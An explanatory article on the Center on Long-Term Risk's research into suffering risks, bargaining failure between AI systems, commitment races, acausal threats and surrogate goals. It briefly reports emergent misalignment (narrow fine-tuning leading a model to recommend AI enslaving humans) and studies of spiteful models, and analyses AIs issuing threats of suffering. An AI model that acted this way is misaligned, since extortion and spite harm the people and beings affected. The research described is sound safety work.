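# The Center on Long-Term Risk on acausal conflict, bargaining failure and s-risks

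## Background: CLR, s-risks and how bargaining fails

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a charity in London that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and how people might prevent this. Volunteers started it in July 2013. According to its *Transparency* page, CLR began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Its money comes from individual donors and institutions such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

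The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) choice of subject follows from an ethical view. On its *About us* page, the staff say their main concern is reducing involuntary suffering in humans, animals and any future artificial minds. They also hold that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. Someone who rejects that second claim can still want to avoid the outcomes CLR worries about, but will probably give them lower priority relative to other dangers, such as human extinction.

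### S-risks and the case for studying conflict

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, described outcomes that bring about severe suffering "on an astronomical scale". CLR has since defined "significant" as large relative to the suffering one should expect in the future, counting only suffering that present action can influence. If the future is big enough, the risk of an event worse than any atrocity in history might therefore not count as an s-risk.

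S-risks need a different explanation from extinction risks. An AI system that is indifferent to humans might kill them all to get their resources, but it has no obvious reason to make anyone suffer on a vast scale. Malevolence could cause such suffering if a sadistic or vengeful agent got hold of powerful technology, or if an AI system came to want others to suffer. It could also happen by accident, for example if designers tried to give a system human values and narrowly missed. A third possible cause is neglect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the term "natural s-risks" for cases where civilisations never make it a priority to reduce needless suffering, much as people now leave wild animals to suffer.

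Conflict can give agents a reason to cause suffering even when nobody values it. Suppose an agent wants resources from an altruist whose top priority is preventing suffering. The agent's most effective threat is then to cause suffering. If the altruist gives in, the agent gets the resources and the suffering never happens. But if the altruist refuses and the agent has committed to following through, the suffering happens, even though both sides would have preferred almost any other outcome. This requires no malice and no error in either side's goals, so it could happen between two AI systems that faithfully serve their respective owners.

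This is why CLR has given conflict so much attention. In March 2021 it judged several "agential" s-risks, those in which agents deliberately cause suffering, to be among the largest s-risks in expectation. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* narrows the main concern to the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems. These are judgements about likelihood and scale, and nobody has measured either. The argument from threats shows one way an s-risk could happen, but how likely that is depends on whether capable agents would let bargaining fail.

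### The agenda of 2019

Jesse Clifton, who later became CLR's executive director, turned this concern into a research programme. CLR posted it as a sequence on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, in December 2019 and on its own website in January 2020. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) is about catastrophic failures of cooperation among actors who have "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These actors could be autonomous machines or humans with powerful but narrow AI tools.

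After an introduction, the agenda has six parts:

- AI strategy and governance, including whether power ends up in one place or many;
- credibility, or when one agent has reason to believe that another will do as it says;
- peaceful bargaining strategies, among them surrogate goals, which are decoy goals meant to draw threats away from what the target values;
- contemporary AI architectures, and what experiments on present systems can reveal about later ones;
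- humans in the loop, since people bargain differently from the players of game theory;
- the foundations of rational agency, including acausal reasoning.

Clifton expects AI to change bargaining in three ways, first by affecting the ability to make credible commitments. Once the target of a one-off threat has refused, carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off and could no longer affect the target's choice, so a rational threatener backs down. The target can work this out in advance and refuse, which makes the threat pointless. But if a machine could prove it had removed its own option of backing down, the target would have reason to give in.

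AI systems may also be able to modify themselves or build successors. If nobody believes an agent's promises or threats, it could hand control to a successor designed to carry them out exactly. Finally, AI systems may be able to model one another far better than people can. In the extreme case, they could read each other's source code, a situation game theorists study as a "program game".

Each of these abilities can support threats as well as agreements. Being able to bind oneself helps a buyer and a seller trust each other, but it also makes an extortionist's threats believable. In a section on the downsides of the research, Clifton acknowledges that insights into credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. The section also mentions the argument that naive use of idealised models of rationality did harm in Cold War strategy. Clifton treats the danger as a question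 for further research, and the agenda has no test for which results would be safe to spread.

### Chicken

The simplest model of a threat that goes wrong is Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each would like the other to swerve. Clifton gives it these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Drive on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

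In the agenda's version of the game, driving on means committing to carry out a threat unless the other side meets one's demands, and swerving means making no such commitment. A crash happens when both sides have committed and both carry out their threats.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Chicken has two in which neither player randomises. In both, one player drives on and the other swerves, but each player prefers the one in which the other swerves. If each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both drive on and get −10. In a third equilibrium, the players randomise independently. With these payoffs, each drives on one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1.

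Chicken differs from the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Chicken, a player who knows that the other will drive on does best to swerve. Disaster comes from a failure to coordinate, and a fair coin would be enough to prevent it. If both agree to flip the coin for who swerves, each has an expected payoff of 0. Neither can gain by breaking the agreement after the flip, because the player who was supposed to swerve would crash and the player who was supposed to drive on would give up a point. If both simply swerve, each also gets 0, but this is less stable because each would be tempted to drive on.

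The advantage of moving first disrupts any such arrangement. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other driver with no good option except to swerve. Both therefore have reason to do it early, perhaps before seeing whether the other has already done it. People in this field call this situation a commitment race.

### Why rational parties fight

Unlike players in a game of Chicken, real opponents can usually talk, divide what they are fighting over, or pay each other. War destroys resources, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to war. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon defended three explanations for why rational states still go to war, and Clifton takes them as the starting point for AI systems too.

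One reason bargaining fails is that the parties cannot credibly commit to a settlement. A state that expects to be much stronger in ten years may promise not to use its strength then, but its rival has little reason to trust the promise and may prefer to fight now.

A second explanation is that the parties have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose a prize is worth 10 and war costs each side 3. A side that is secretly strong, and expects to win nine times in ten, values war at 9 − 3 = 6. If either side might be that strong, a settlement that is certain to keep the peace has to give each of them 6, because a weak side can always pretend to be strong. That would take 12, but the prize is worth only 10. If war cost each side 5 instead, a strong side would settle for 4, and the prize could be divided peacefully. Clifton reports a general result of this kind by Mark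 Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who proved that, under their assumptions, a peaceful settlement exists if and only if war is costly enough. This is mildly reassuring for very destructive conflicts, but the proof assumes that the parties start from the same prior beliefs and agree on how strength translates into chances of victory, and Clifton doubts that AI systems could count on either.

Fearon's remaining explanation is that the parties cannot divide the stakes, as with a holy site or a throne. Robert Powell answered it with a case that Clifton presents as "simulated conflict". Suppose the prize is again worth 10, each side again loses 3 by fighting, and both agree that the first side would win a war with probability 0.6. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 to the first side and 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 to the second. If they instead consult a war simulator they both trust, or hold a lottery with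 the same odds, and give the whole prize to the winner, the first side expects 6 and the second 4. Each side expects 3 more than it would from war, even though the prize is not divided.

Clifton concludes that indivisible stakes are the least plausible of the three explanations, and the example supports that. It also shows that a lottery depends on the other two conditions. The loser of the draw gets nothing, but going to war would still be worth 3 to the first side or 1 to the second, so the loser will fight unless something binds it to the result. The lottery also needs an agreed probability. If each side is convinced that it would win nine times in ten, each values war at 6, and no lottery over a prize of 10 can offer both that much.

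By 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk was using a longer list of causes, which kept uncertainty and the inability to commit, left out indivisible stakes, and added three others. Agents may misread a signal and punish a defection that never happened, as nearly occurred when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear launch and the officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether the report was real. They may make incompatible commitments, as in the game of Chicken. Or they may not want a mutually beneficial agreement, and may even value harm to others for its own sake, which blurs the line between conflict and malevolence.

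### Reasoning about agents one never meets

In all these models the parties are in causal contact, so they can threaten, inspect, pay or attack one another. CLR is also interested in agents that cannot affect each other, and whose choices are linked only because they reason alike or hold models of each other. Theories of rational choice disagree about whether such a link should matter to a decision.

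Clifton writes the expected utility of an action *a* as the sum of P(*a* → *o*) × *u*(*o*) over all possible outcomes *o*, where P(*a* → *o*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and *u*(*o*) is the outcome's value. Decision theories differ in how they interpret the arrow. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Evidential decision theory counts everything the action is evidence for, including what other people have probably chosen. In logical decision theories, which come largely from the AI safety community, the agent asks what would follow if every system running the same decision procedure produced the same output.

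Douglas Hofstadter's letter game illustrates the difference. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without communicating. Each C adds 2 dollars to every other participant's payoff, and each D adds 5 dollars to the sender's own. Hofstadter tells them in the letter that he chose them all for their skill at reasoning about strange situations like this. Each cares only about their own money. Everyone gets 38 dollars if all twenty answer C, 2 from each of the other nineteen, but only 5 dollars if all answer D.

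A causal decision theorist answers D. If *k* of the others choose C, answering C yields 2*k* dollars and answering D yields 2*k* + 5, so D is 5 dollars better for every value of *k*. This holds even if the causal theorist is sure that the others will reason the same way and reach the same answer, because sending C would not change what anyone else sends. Twenty such people get 5 dollars each, and any one of them would have earned nothing by sending C alone.

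An evidential decision theorist treats her own answer as evidence about the others' answers. If it is nearly certain that theirs match hers, she expects about 38 dollars from answering C and about 5 from answering D. A weaker correlation is also enough. Let *p* be the probability that another participant answers C given that she does, and *q* the probability given that she answers D. Then C is better whenever 38*p* is greater than 38*q* + 5, that is, when *p* exceeds *q* by more than about 0.13. On a logical decision theory, participants who run the same procedure are choosing one output for all twenty and should also pick C. If their procedures are only similar, the answer is less clear, because the theory then needs an account of how similar they must be.

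Without trying to settle the dispute, Clifton assumes an "acausal stance" for the purposes of the research agenda, meaning any theory other than the causal one. He cites reasons for taking this stance seriously, such as arguments that others can exploit causal decision theorists, but also notes that academic philosophers have been largely critical of functional decision theory, a leading logical theory. If the acausal stance is right, the stakes could be very large, because a vast or infinite universe may contain enormous numbers of similar reasoners. The hope of cooperating with them based on that similarity is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Clifton suggests that getting an AI system's decision theory right may matter more than getting its goals right.

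The theory behind that suggestion was thin. Clifton gives three ways to define what it means for distant agents' choices to depend on each other and does not choose between them. Two of the studies that this part of the agenda draws on were unpublished drafts, one a bargaining model of ECL and the other an analysis of how much an agent can learn about distant civilisations from simulations. The models of war also do not carry over directly, because agents that never meet cannot send inspectors or make side payments, and a threat between them can work only through each one's model of the other.

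### CLR since the agenda

Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025, and Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director. Taylor left in August. In December, CLR reported that Cook was still managing director and that Niels Warncke was leading the empirical research.

The new leadership also moved CLR closer to the mainstream of AI safety. CLR's *2025 Plans* devoted most of the planned research effort to language-model experiments that AI companies and other safety researchers would recognise as useful. The team chose to study "model personas", the bundles of correlated traits that a model displays. Its researchers contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated ways, for instance by recommending that AI enslave humans. They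 have also studied whether training on games in which one player's gain is another's loss makes models spiteful. In July 2026, CLR's *Summer Update 2026* announced that the team would narrow this work to malevolent personas. CLR's *Research* page now lists an agenda called "Preventing Malevolent AI" in place of the older one.

The 2019 agenda continues mainly in the conceptual half of CLR's work, which Anthony DiGiovanni leads. This work concerns safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. CLR published a new SPI agenda in April 2026 and said three months later that a staff shortage was holding the work back. The staff see SPIs as promising for acausal bargaining as well as for ordinary conflict. Their acausal work has been less public. In 2025 they condensed earlier internal writing on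 an "overseer's manual", meant to prevent high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade, for a few collaborators.

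## The dispute over whether capable agents would avoid catastrophic conflict

War leaves every side worse off than some deal they could have made. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that expecting intelligent agents to find the deal for this reason conflates two standards. A choice is optimal *ex post* if it turned out better than the alternatives, and optimal *ex ante* if it was the best bet given what the agent knew at the time. Two agents can each take a gamble that is sensible ex ante and both regret the resulting war ex post.

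### Commitment races

In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two AIs negotiating over a resource. Each can build a successor that is bound to demand 60% of it, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in the demand during that delay, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can lower its own.

An example with invented payoffs shows why an AI might take this risk. Suppose that two AIs that both lock in end up in conflict and get nothing, that two flexible AIs split the resource equally, and that a flexible AI facing a locked-in demand for 60% accepts the remaining 40%. Let *q* be the probability that the other AI locks in. Locking in yields 60(1 − *q*) percent of the resource on average, and staying flexible yields 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q* percent, so locking in is better whenever *q* is below 0.2. If each AI puts *q* at 0.1,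 each expects 54% from locking in and 49% from staying flexible, so both lock in and get nothing.

Accurate beliefs would reduce conflict but not eliminate it. In the equilibrium where the two AIs randomise independently, each locks in one time in five and they fight one time in 25. An AI's decision to lock in also depends on how bad fighting would be. If fighting were as bad as losing 100, an AI would lock in only if it put *q* below about 0.07. If fighting still left each side with 30, it would lock in at any *q* below 0.5.

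An AI could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it discovers a clash, but the Center on Long-Term Risk explains that the other AI can exploit this promise. If A will fall back to 40% whenever B's demand is incompatible with its own, B risks nothing by irrevocably demanding 60%. A can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to make its own demand irrevocable, and B can reason the same way.

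Kokotajlo (2019) described the general pattern in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post that CLR also lists on its website. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and a coward, because it gives in to credible threats unless the damage to its reputation would be too great. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate to whoever commits later. An agent counts as second if it learned about the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time, so the idea can apply even to agents that never meet.

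Agents that want to be fair can still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B uses the Nash solution. Each could gain at most 10, and A can have 5 at no cost to B, but each further unit for A costs B 2. The Nash solution then gives A 5 and B 10, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If A insists on 6.7 and B insists on 10, no deal satisfies both, and each considers the other a bully.

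One objection is that such capable agents would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to foresee it. Others point out that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that an AI can bind itself by altering its code, that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against, and that concern for reputation may restrain them less. These are reasons to doubt the comparison with humans, but they don't establish how often such races would occur. Kokotajlo did not expect disastrous commitments by default and was not certain that the problem was big, but he thought the stakes justified much more work on it, especially if acausal trade turned out to be real.

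### From commitment races to acausal threats

The AIs in the 60% example can eventually inspect or attack each other. CLR has not published a complete argument that bargaining between agents with no causal contact could also lead to s-risks. One can reconstruct such an argument in five steps from what its researchers and others have written, but the last step goes beyond CLR's public texts.

*Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) describes a standard story of trade in which one civilisation values animal welfare and another values beautiful paperclips. Each models the other, and without communicating they agree that the first will make some paperclips and the second will give some animals happy lives. The story also has a threatening version, in which the second civilisation commits to making animals suffer unless the first makes paperclips.

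Acausal bargaining matters only if the world is large. If the universe is small, or civilisations capable of such reasoning are extremely rare, there may be nobody to bargain with. Clifton cites the physicist Max Tegmark for the possibility that the world is infinite. The agents must also care about events they will never observe. The article *acausal trade*, on the forum LessWrong, answers doubts about this by pointing out that people care about suffering in faraway countries, and even about people who died long ago.

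The next step, which causal decision theorists reject, is that agents act on non-causal dependence. Clifton mentions a wager in favour of doing so. In a large world, an agent has far more influence if its choices count as evidence about others' choices, so an agent unsure of the right decision theory should give that possibility extra weight. He offers three possible definitions of the dependence: two agents tend to choose alike across some class of problems, an agent's choice is evidence about how many agents in the world choose that way, or the agents have similar source code.

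ECL relies on this dependence for cooperation. Agents that reason alike can still want different things, so they would need to compromise between their values. Johannes Treutlein drafted a bargaining model of ECL in 2019, and Clifton reports that it left several questions open. Such a correlation might even discourage threats, since an agent that decides to threaten others gets evidence that similar agents are making threats too, perhaps ones that target its own values. The case for acausal threats therefore depends more on prediction than on similarity.

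A threat between distant agents works only if each has a good enough model of the other. The threatener must predict whether the target would give in, and the target must know about the threat and predict whether the threatener would carry it out. Kokotajlo thinks credibility is easier to achieve in this setting because the other agents in effect observe one's thoughts, which makes bluffing impossible. But Anni Leskelä's unpublished 2019 draft dealt with fundamental limits on using simulations to learn about distant agents, and Clifton notes that gains from acausal trade may require such simulations. If those limits are severe, threats would fail along with trades.

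Critch thinks simulation is the wrong method because if A simulates B while B simulates A, the simulations nest without end. Each agent could instead write an argument or a formal proof about the other, and results in mathematical logic such as Löb's theorem show how such proofs can finish without a regress. A later review of Critch's post objected that searching for proofs is intractable, and that nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) treats acausal interactions as potentially important, but a related comment raises a similar worry that cooperation between different language models may need quite advanced capabilities as well as the inclination to cooperate.

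The fourth step is that distant agents make incompatible commitments. In the 60% example, the AIs clash because each commits before it can verify what the other has done. Clifton notes that transparency between rivals can prevent some dangerous commitments, since a country that monitors another may spot a doomsday device while it is still being built. Agents in causally disconnected regions cannot monitor each other, so they can never directly verify each other's commitments.

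This step is in tension with the previous one. If the agents model each other very well, each should foresee the other's commitment and avoid the clash, and if they model each other poorly, a threat has little influence on its target. The argument needs agents that could learn a lot about each other but choose not to do so before committing. DiGiovanni argues that they might choose this because an agent that learns what the other demands loses the chance to influence that demand. Such agents are possible, then, but the argument applies to fewer cases than "distant agents can model each other" would suggest.

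Finally, agents would have to carry out threats whose harm consists of suffering. Clifton distinguishes threats against an AI delegate's own objectives, such as its resources, from threats against what its human overseers ultimately value, and suspects that the latter might be much worse. Agents outside causal contact cannot destroy each other's resources. They can only do something in their own region that the other would hate, which could mean creating suffering if the target is altruistic. This extension to agents outside causal contact is a reconstruction. It fails if targets reliably refuse and threateners know this, or if a threatener can quietly drop its commitment. The target can never see whether the threatener followed through, so the incentive to do so must come entirely from the target's ability to predict the threatener's behavior in advance.

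Doubt about any of these five steps weakens the whole argument. The case for s-risks from ordinary conflict does not depend on these steps, because AIs that share a planet can threaten each other regardless of the size of the universe or which decision theory is correct.

### CLR's public statements on acausal risk

Clifton devotes most of his discussion of acausal reasoning to what agents could gain from it. For the dangers, he mainly cites a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of ways that reasoning about distant agents could expose one to harm. He says that researchers must deal with these issues before ECL and acausal trade become serious possibilities. Kokotajlo gives the most explicit warning in his post, where he imagines an AI with good values getting into "fights across the multiverse" with other value systems and says we would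 then wish we had built a paperclip maximiser.

In its 2025 review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) calls work on this danger "acausal safety" and includes the overseer's manual in it. Clifton's earlier research agenda discusses a manual for humans who supervise AI delegates and suggests including advice on crisis bargaining. CLR planned to hire someone in 2026 whose job would include coordinating researchers in acausal safety.

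The manual is not public, but the Center on Long-Term Risk points to a post by DiGiovanni on ways AIs might need to be "wiser" to avoid high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade. The post lists topics on which an AI should have sound views before doing anything irreversible, including decision theory, what makes a belief rational, how to reason from the fact of its own existence, and how to allow for possibilities it has not thought of.

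The list matters because evidence may not settle these questions. An AI's policy for acausal trade depends on its prior beliefs about other agents' policies, and it may avoid evidence about those policies to protect its bargaining position. Even an AI that wants to do what its developers intend could start from the wrong philosophical assumptions and pass them on to its successors. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent commits to accepting any offer above 20% because it fears conflict. It could have demanded more if it had thought of a better policy in time.

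### Fair policies and updateless agents

Yudkowsky believes that capable agents would not reward anyone for committing first. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky would accept an equal split, but if the proposer demanded 6 dollars, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer would get slightly less than 5 dollars on average. The proposer would therefore gain nothing by demanding more than half, even after committing to that demand early.

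DiGiovanni calls this approach the Fair Policy and argues that it deters greedy demands only from agents that choose their demands in response to it. An agent using the policy deliberately avoids responding to the other side's demand, for fear of exploitation, and the other side may do the same. The other side might reason that many agents give in to unconditional demands, and commit to demanding 6 dollars without considering the first agent's policy. Both then get nothing about one time in six.

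The gap would close if practically every capable agent adopted the Fair Policy, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Two AIs may aspire to the same decision theory and still model a negotiation differently or notice different evidence. There is also no single best way to bargain for competition to select, because how well a method works depends on the opponents. AIs that learned to bargain against different opponents could therefore learn different methods. A commenter suggested that an AI might learn from experience or from source code that most others accept only fair deals. DiGiovanni agreed that this was important, but replied that an agent committed to a high demand could likewise expect others to notice and adjust.

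Yudkowsky has also proposed a procedure for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for both sides, and then offers a series of fallbacks, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two should reach a deal through these fallbacks. They lose a little compared with the best deal, but neither gains by starting from a more self-serving idea of fairness.

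DiGiovanni accepts that this works once both sides have agreed to it. But an AI called Clippy might refuse to agree if it is confident that its opponent, Friendly, would otherwise back down. Clippy's concern is that Friendly will start with a higher demand, knowing that the procedure rules out the worst conflicts. Friendly could promise not to, but would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused. Proving how it would have behaved under different beliefs may be harder than proving most other commitments.

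The disagreement is mostly about how confident to be that capable agents would avoid catastrophic conflict. DiGiovanni expects that on the whole they would, because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than aggressive demands. But he rejects the claim that they almost certainly would, because an AI's values and prior beliefs could differ greatly from ours. An AI that would lose little from a conflict, or is sure that others will yield, may find the risk worth taking.

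Some people think updateless agents can avoid the race to make commitments. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it received certain information, even if that information now makes another action look better. It does not need to commit early, because it can work out later what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent foolish commitments, such as one an agent makes only because it has not yet thought of some impartial way to divide the gains. But two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are still in a game of Chicken, where each has reason to hold firm if it expects the other to give in. They may also have different prior expectations.

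Kokotajlo is even more worried. He regards becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, so it can itself be a move in the race. An agent has to decide how long to think before becoming updateless, and those observing its thoughts may reward it for deciding early. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a simple solution, in which an agent avoids simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon found a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, leaving a weaker hope that the solution could keep a clash from becoming a disaster if the commitments overlap only slightly.

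### Shared norms

Critch thinks the focus on individual threats distorts the picture of acausal reasoning. A civilisation would do better to ask what distant civilisations in general would value than to model one particular partner, since many of them could then reward it at once. Civilisations could also agree on norms and refuse certain kinds of trade. Critch expects respect for boundaries to be one such norm. For example, a civilisation should get a distant one's consent before filling the other's region with copies of itself. On this view, dwelling on the worst possible trades is a poor way to find good ones, and acausal reasoning mostly supports familiar values such as nonviolence and honesty.

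If such norms were strong, they would undercut the fourth and fifth steps of the argument from threats. Critch does not claim they are that strong, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover or obey them. The reviewer who doubted his use of proofs also thought that powerful agents might have less reason to be nice, and that it was unclear whom the norms would protect, since humans might not count as advanced enough or might already count as defectors because of how they treat animals.

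DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of problem for AIs in general, and the distinction also applies here. In a collective action problem, everyone prefers the same outcome and needs a way to reach it, whereas in a bargaining problem the parties want different outcomes, each of which would be better than conflict. Distant civilisations might all want some norm against threats and still disagree about what counts as a threat, much as Kokotajlo's two AIs disagree about what counts as bullying. How far Critch's optimism is justified depends on whether reflection leads most civilisations to the same norms, and on how much harm the exceptions could do. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, takes the exceptions seriously enough to consider shaping the values of AI systems that humans fail to align, so that they are at least not spiteful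 towards civilisations they never meet.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would reject the acausal argument at its second step. A distant threatener will act the same way whether or not its target makes any paperclips, so the target refuses to use resources making them. A causal threatener has no reason to make the threat either, because it cannot cause a distant agent to do anything. If all powerful agents reasoned like this at the moment of choice, there would be nothing to bargain over.

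Supporters of acausal theories often say that these theories "win", pointing to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Players who do so tend to get rich. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to taking one box but sees no clear pressure that would make acausal reasoners more common. A causal agent that expects such a problem can commit in advance to taking one box, because the commitment causes the predictor to expect it. He also cites a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) that, under some assumptions, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms can settle only on policies that take both boxes.

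This argument, which comes from one of CLR's own researchers, weakens the case for acausal threats but has little bearing on AIs in causal contact. DiGiovanni points out that agents that reason only causally can cooperate by reading each other's programs, for example by using a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. They can bind themselves to aggressive demands in the same way, so commitment races remain possible even between agents that all reject acausal reasoning.

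One could also leave these puzzles to future AIs, which should be better at decision theory than people. DiGiovanni agrees that some of the work can wait, but doubts that AIs that are good at other problems will necessarily be good at this one, especially if early AIs have to commit before they have thought it through. People may also commit an AI too early, for instance by training it to follow the Fair Policy without any other protection against a clash.

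## Surrogate goals: whether threats can be redirected

Capable agents may sometimes refuse a threat, and the threatener may then carry it out. A surrogate goal is a way to make that outcome less harmful. Someone who hands decisions over to an AI system gives it an extra goal that they don't care about themselves. If a threatener targets the extra goal, the system may still give in and lose resources. But if it refuses and the threatener follows through, the harm falls on something the owner never valued.

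According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Tobias Baumann first published and named it the next year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Researchers now treat surrogate goals as one kind of safe Pareto improvement.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently considered a similar idea. He imagined an AI whose goals match human values exactly. If an error flipped the sign of those goals, the AI would produce whatever humans hate most, and an extortionist could threaten to do the same. His decoy was a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, which the AI would regard as the worst possible thing. A malfunctioning AI would then fill the universe with harmless paper. Yudkowsky concluded that the decoy would fail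 because the AI would have a reason to get rid of it.

### Baumann's requirements

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. If this works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she now finds the sphere horrifying, but nobody dies if she refuses.

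The new goal should not interfere with her other goals. Platinum spheres of that size practically never occur by chance, so she will rarely spend resources on preventing them. She could also limit the goal to spheres made to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

Bob must also have a reason not to threaten Alice's original goal. If her surrogate goal were to prevent murder, he could threaten both goals with one death threat. Even if the goals are unrelated, he might threaten both to make his threat stronger. Baumann suggests that Alice should dislike larger spheres more, so that a threatener who wants a stronger threat can threaten to make a larger sphere instead.

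Above all, Baumann wants the change to be "threatener-neutral", meaning it leaves threateners neither better nor worse off. If it made threats less profitable, threateners would have a reason to punish agents for adopting surrogate goals. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, because an agent still deciding whether to change cares only about that goal. If the change made threats more profitable, it would attract more of them and give extortionists more resources. A policy of never giving in isn't threatener-neutral because it leaves threateners worse off, but Baumann thinks such policies may still be valuable once a surrogate goal is in place to divert punishment from the original one.

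Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances vary. Better mining could make platinum cheap, or other industries could use it up, and some threateners will have more of it than others. Baumann therefore suggests a rule that picks a surrogate to fit each situation, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to threaten as the original goal.

Surrogate goals are more complicated when other people share the threatened goal. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, no single surrogate threat puts pressure on all of them, and Bob may go back to the death threat. But if people whose goals overlap only partly all choose the same surrogate, some will lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted someone else. Baumann would like everyone to use a shared rule that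 assigns similar surrogates to similar goals. He does not know how agents would agree on one, and some might gain by departing from it.

### The threat game in CLR's agenda

Clifton put numbers on the idea in a game between a threatener and a target whose delegate has a surrogate goal. The first number in each cell is the target's payoff and the second is the threatener's:

| | Threaten true goal | Threaten surrogate goal | No threat |
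|---|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Refuse** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

The delegate itself values an executed surrogate threat at −10, the same as an executed threat against the true goal, so it has equal reason to give in to either. Choosing the surrogate leaves the threatener 0.1 better off if the delegate refuses and no worse off if it gives in.

Suppose the delegate gives in 80% of the time. A threat against the true goal is then worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−10) = −6 to the target and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6 to the threatener. A threat against the surrogate goal is worth −4 to the target and 3.62 to the threatener. The target's gain of 2 comes entirely from the 20% of cases in which the delegate refuses, so the target would gain nothing if its delegate always gave in.

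The small discount makes threats slightly more attractive. If *g* is the probability that the delegate gives in, threatening the true goal benefits the threatener on average when 5*g* − 2(1 − *g*) is above zero, that is, when *g* exceeds about 28.6%. For the surrogate goal, the threshold is about 27.5%. If *g* is between these two figures, the target is worse off for having the surrogate. At 28%, for example, it would receive no threat without the surrogate, but with the surrogate it is threatened and loses 1.4 on average. That range is narrow in Clifton's game, but a larger discount would widen it.

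### Credibility

Bob chooses his threat based on what he believes about Alice. If he thinks the surrogate goal is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before, and she will be no worse off than if she had never tried. Convincing him is hard because once Alice really dreads the spheres, she has a reason to hide that fear. Baumann notes that announcing the change is easier before she makes it.

Behaviour can also be evidence of an agent's goals, but Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that relying on this evidence conflicts with non-interference. An agent that often goes out of its way to avoid death clearly values survival. If its surrogate goal never affects what it does, observers have no such evidence for that goal. The agent could spend some resources on the surrogate goal to make it believable, leaving fewer for its real goals.

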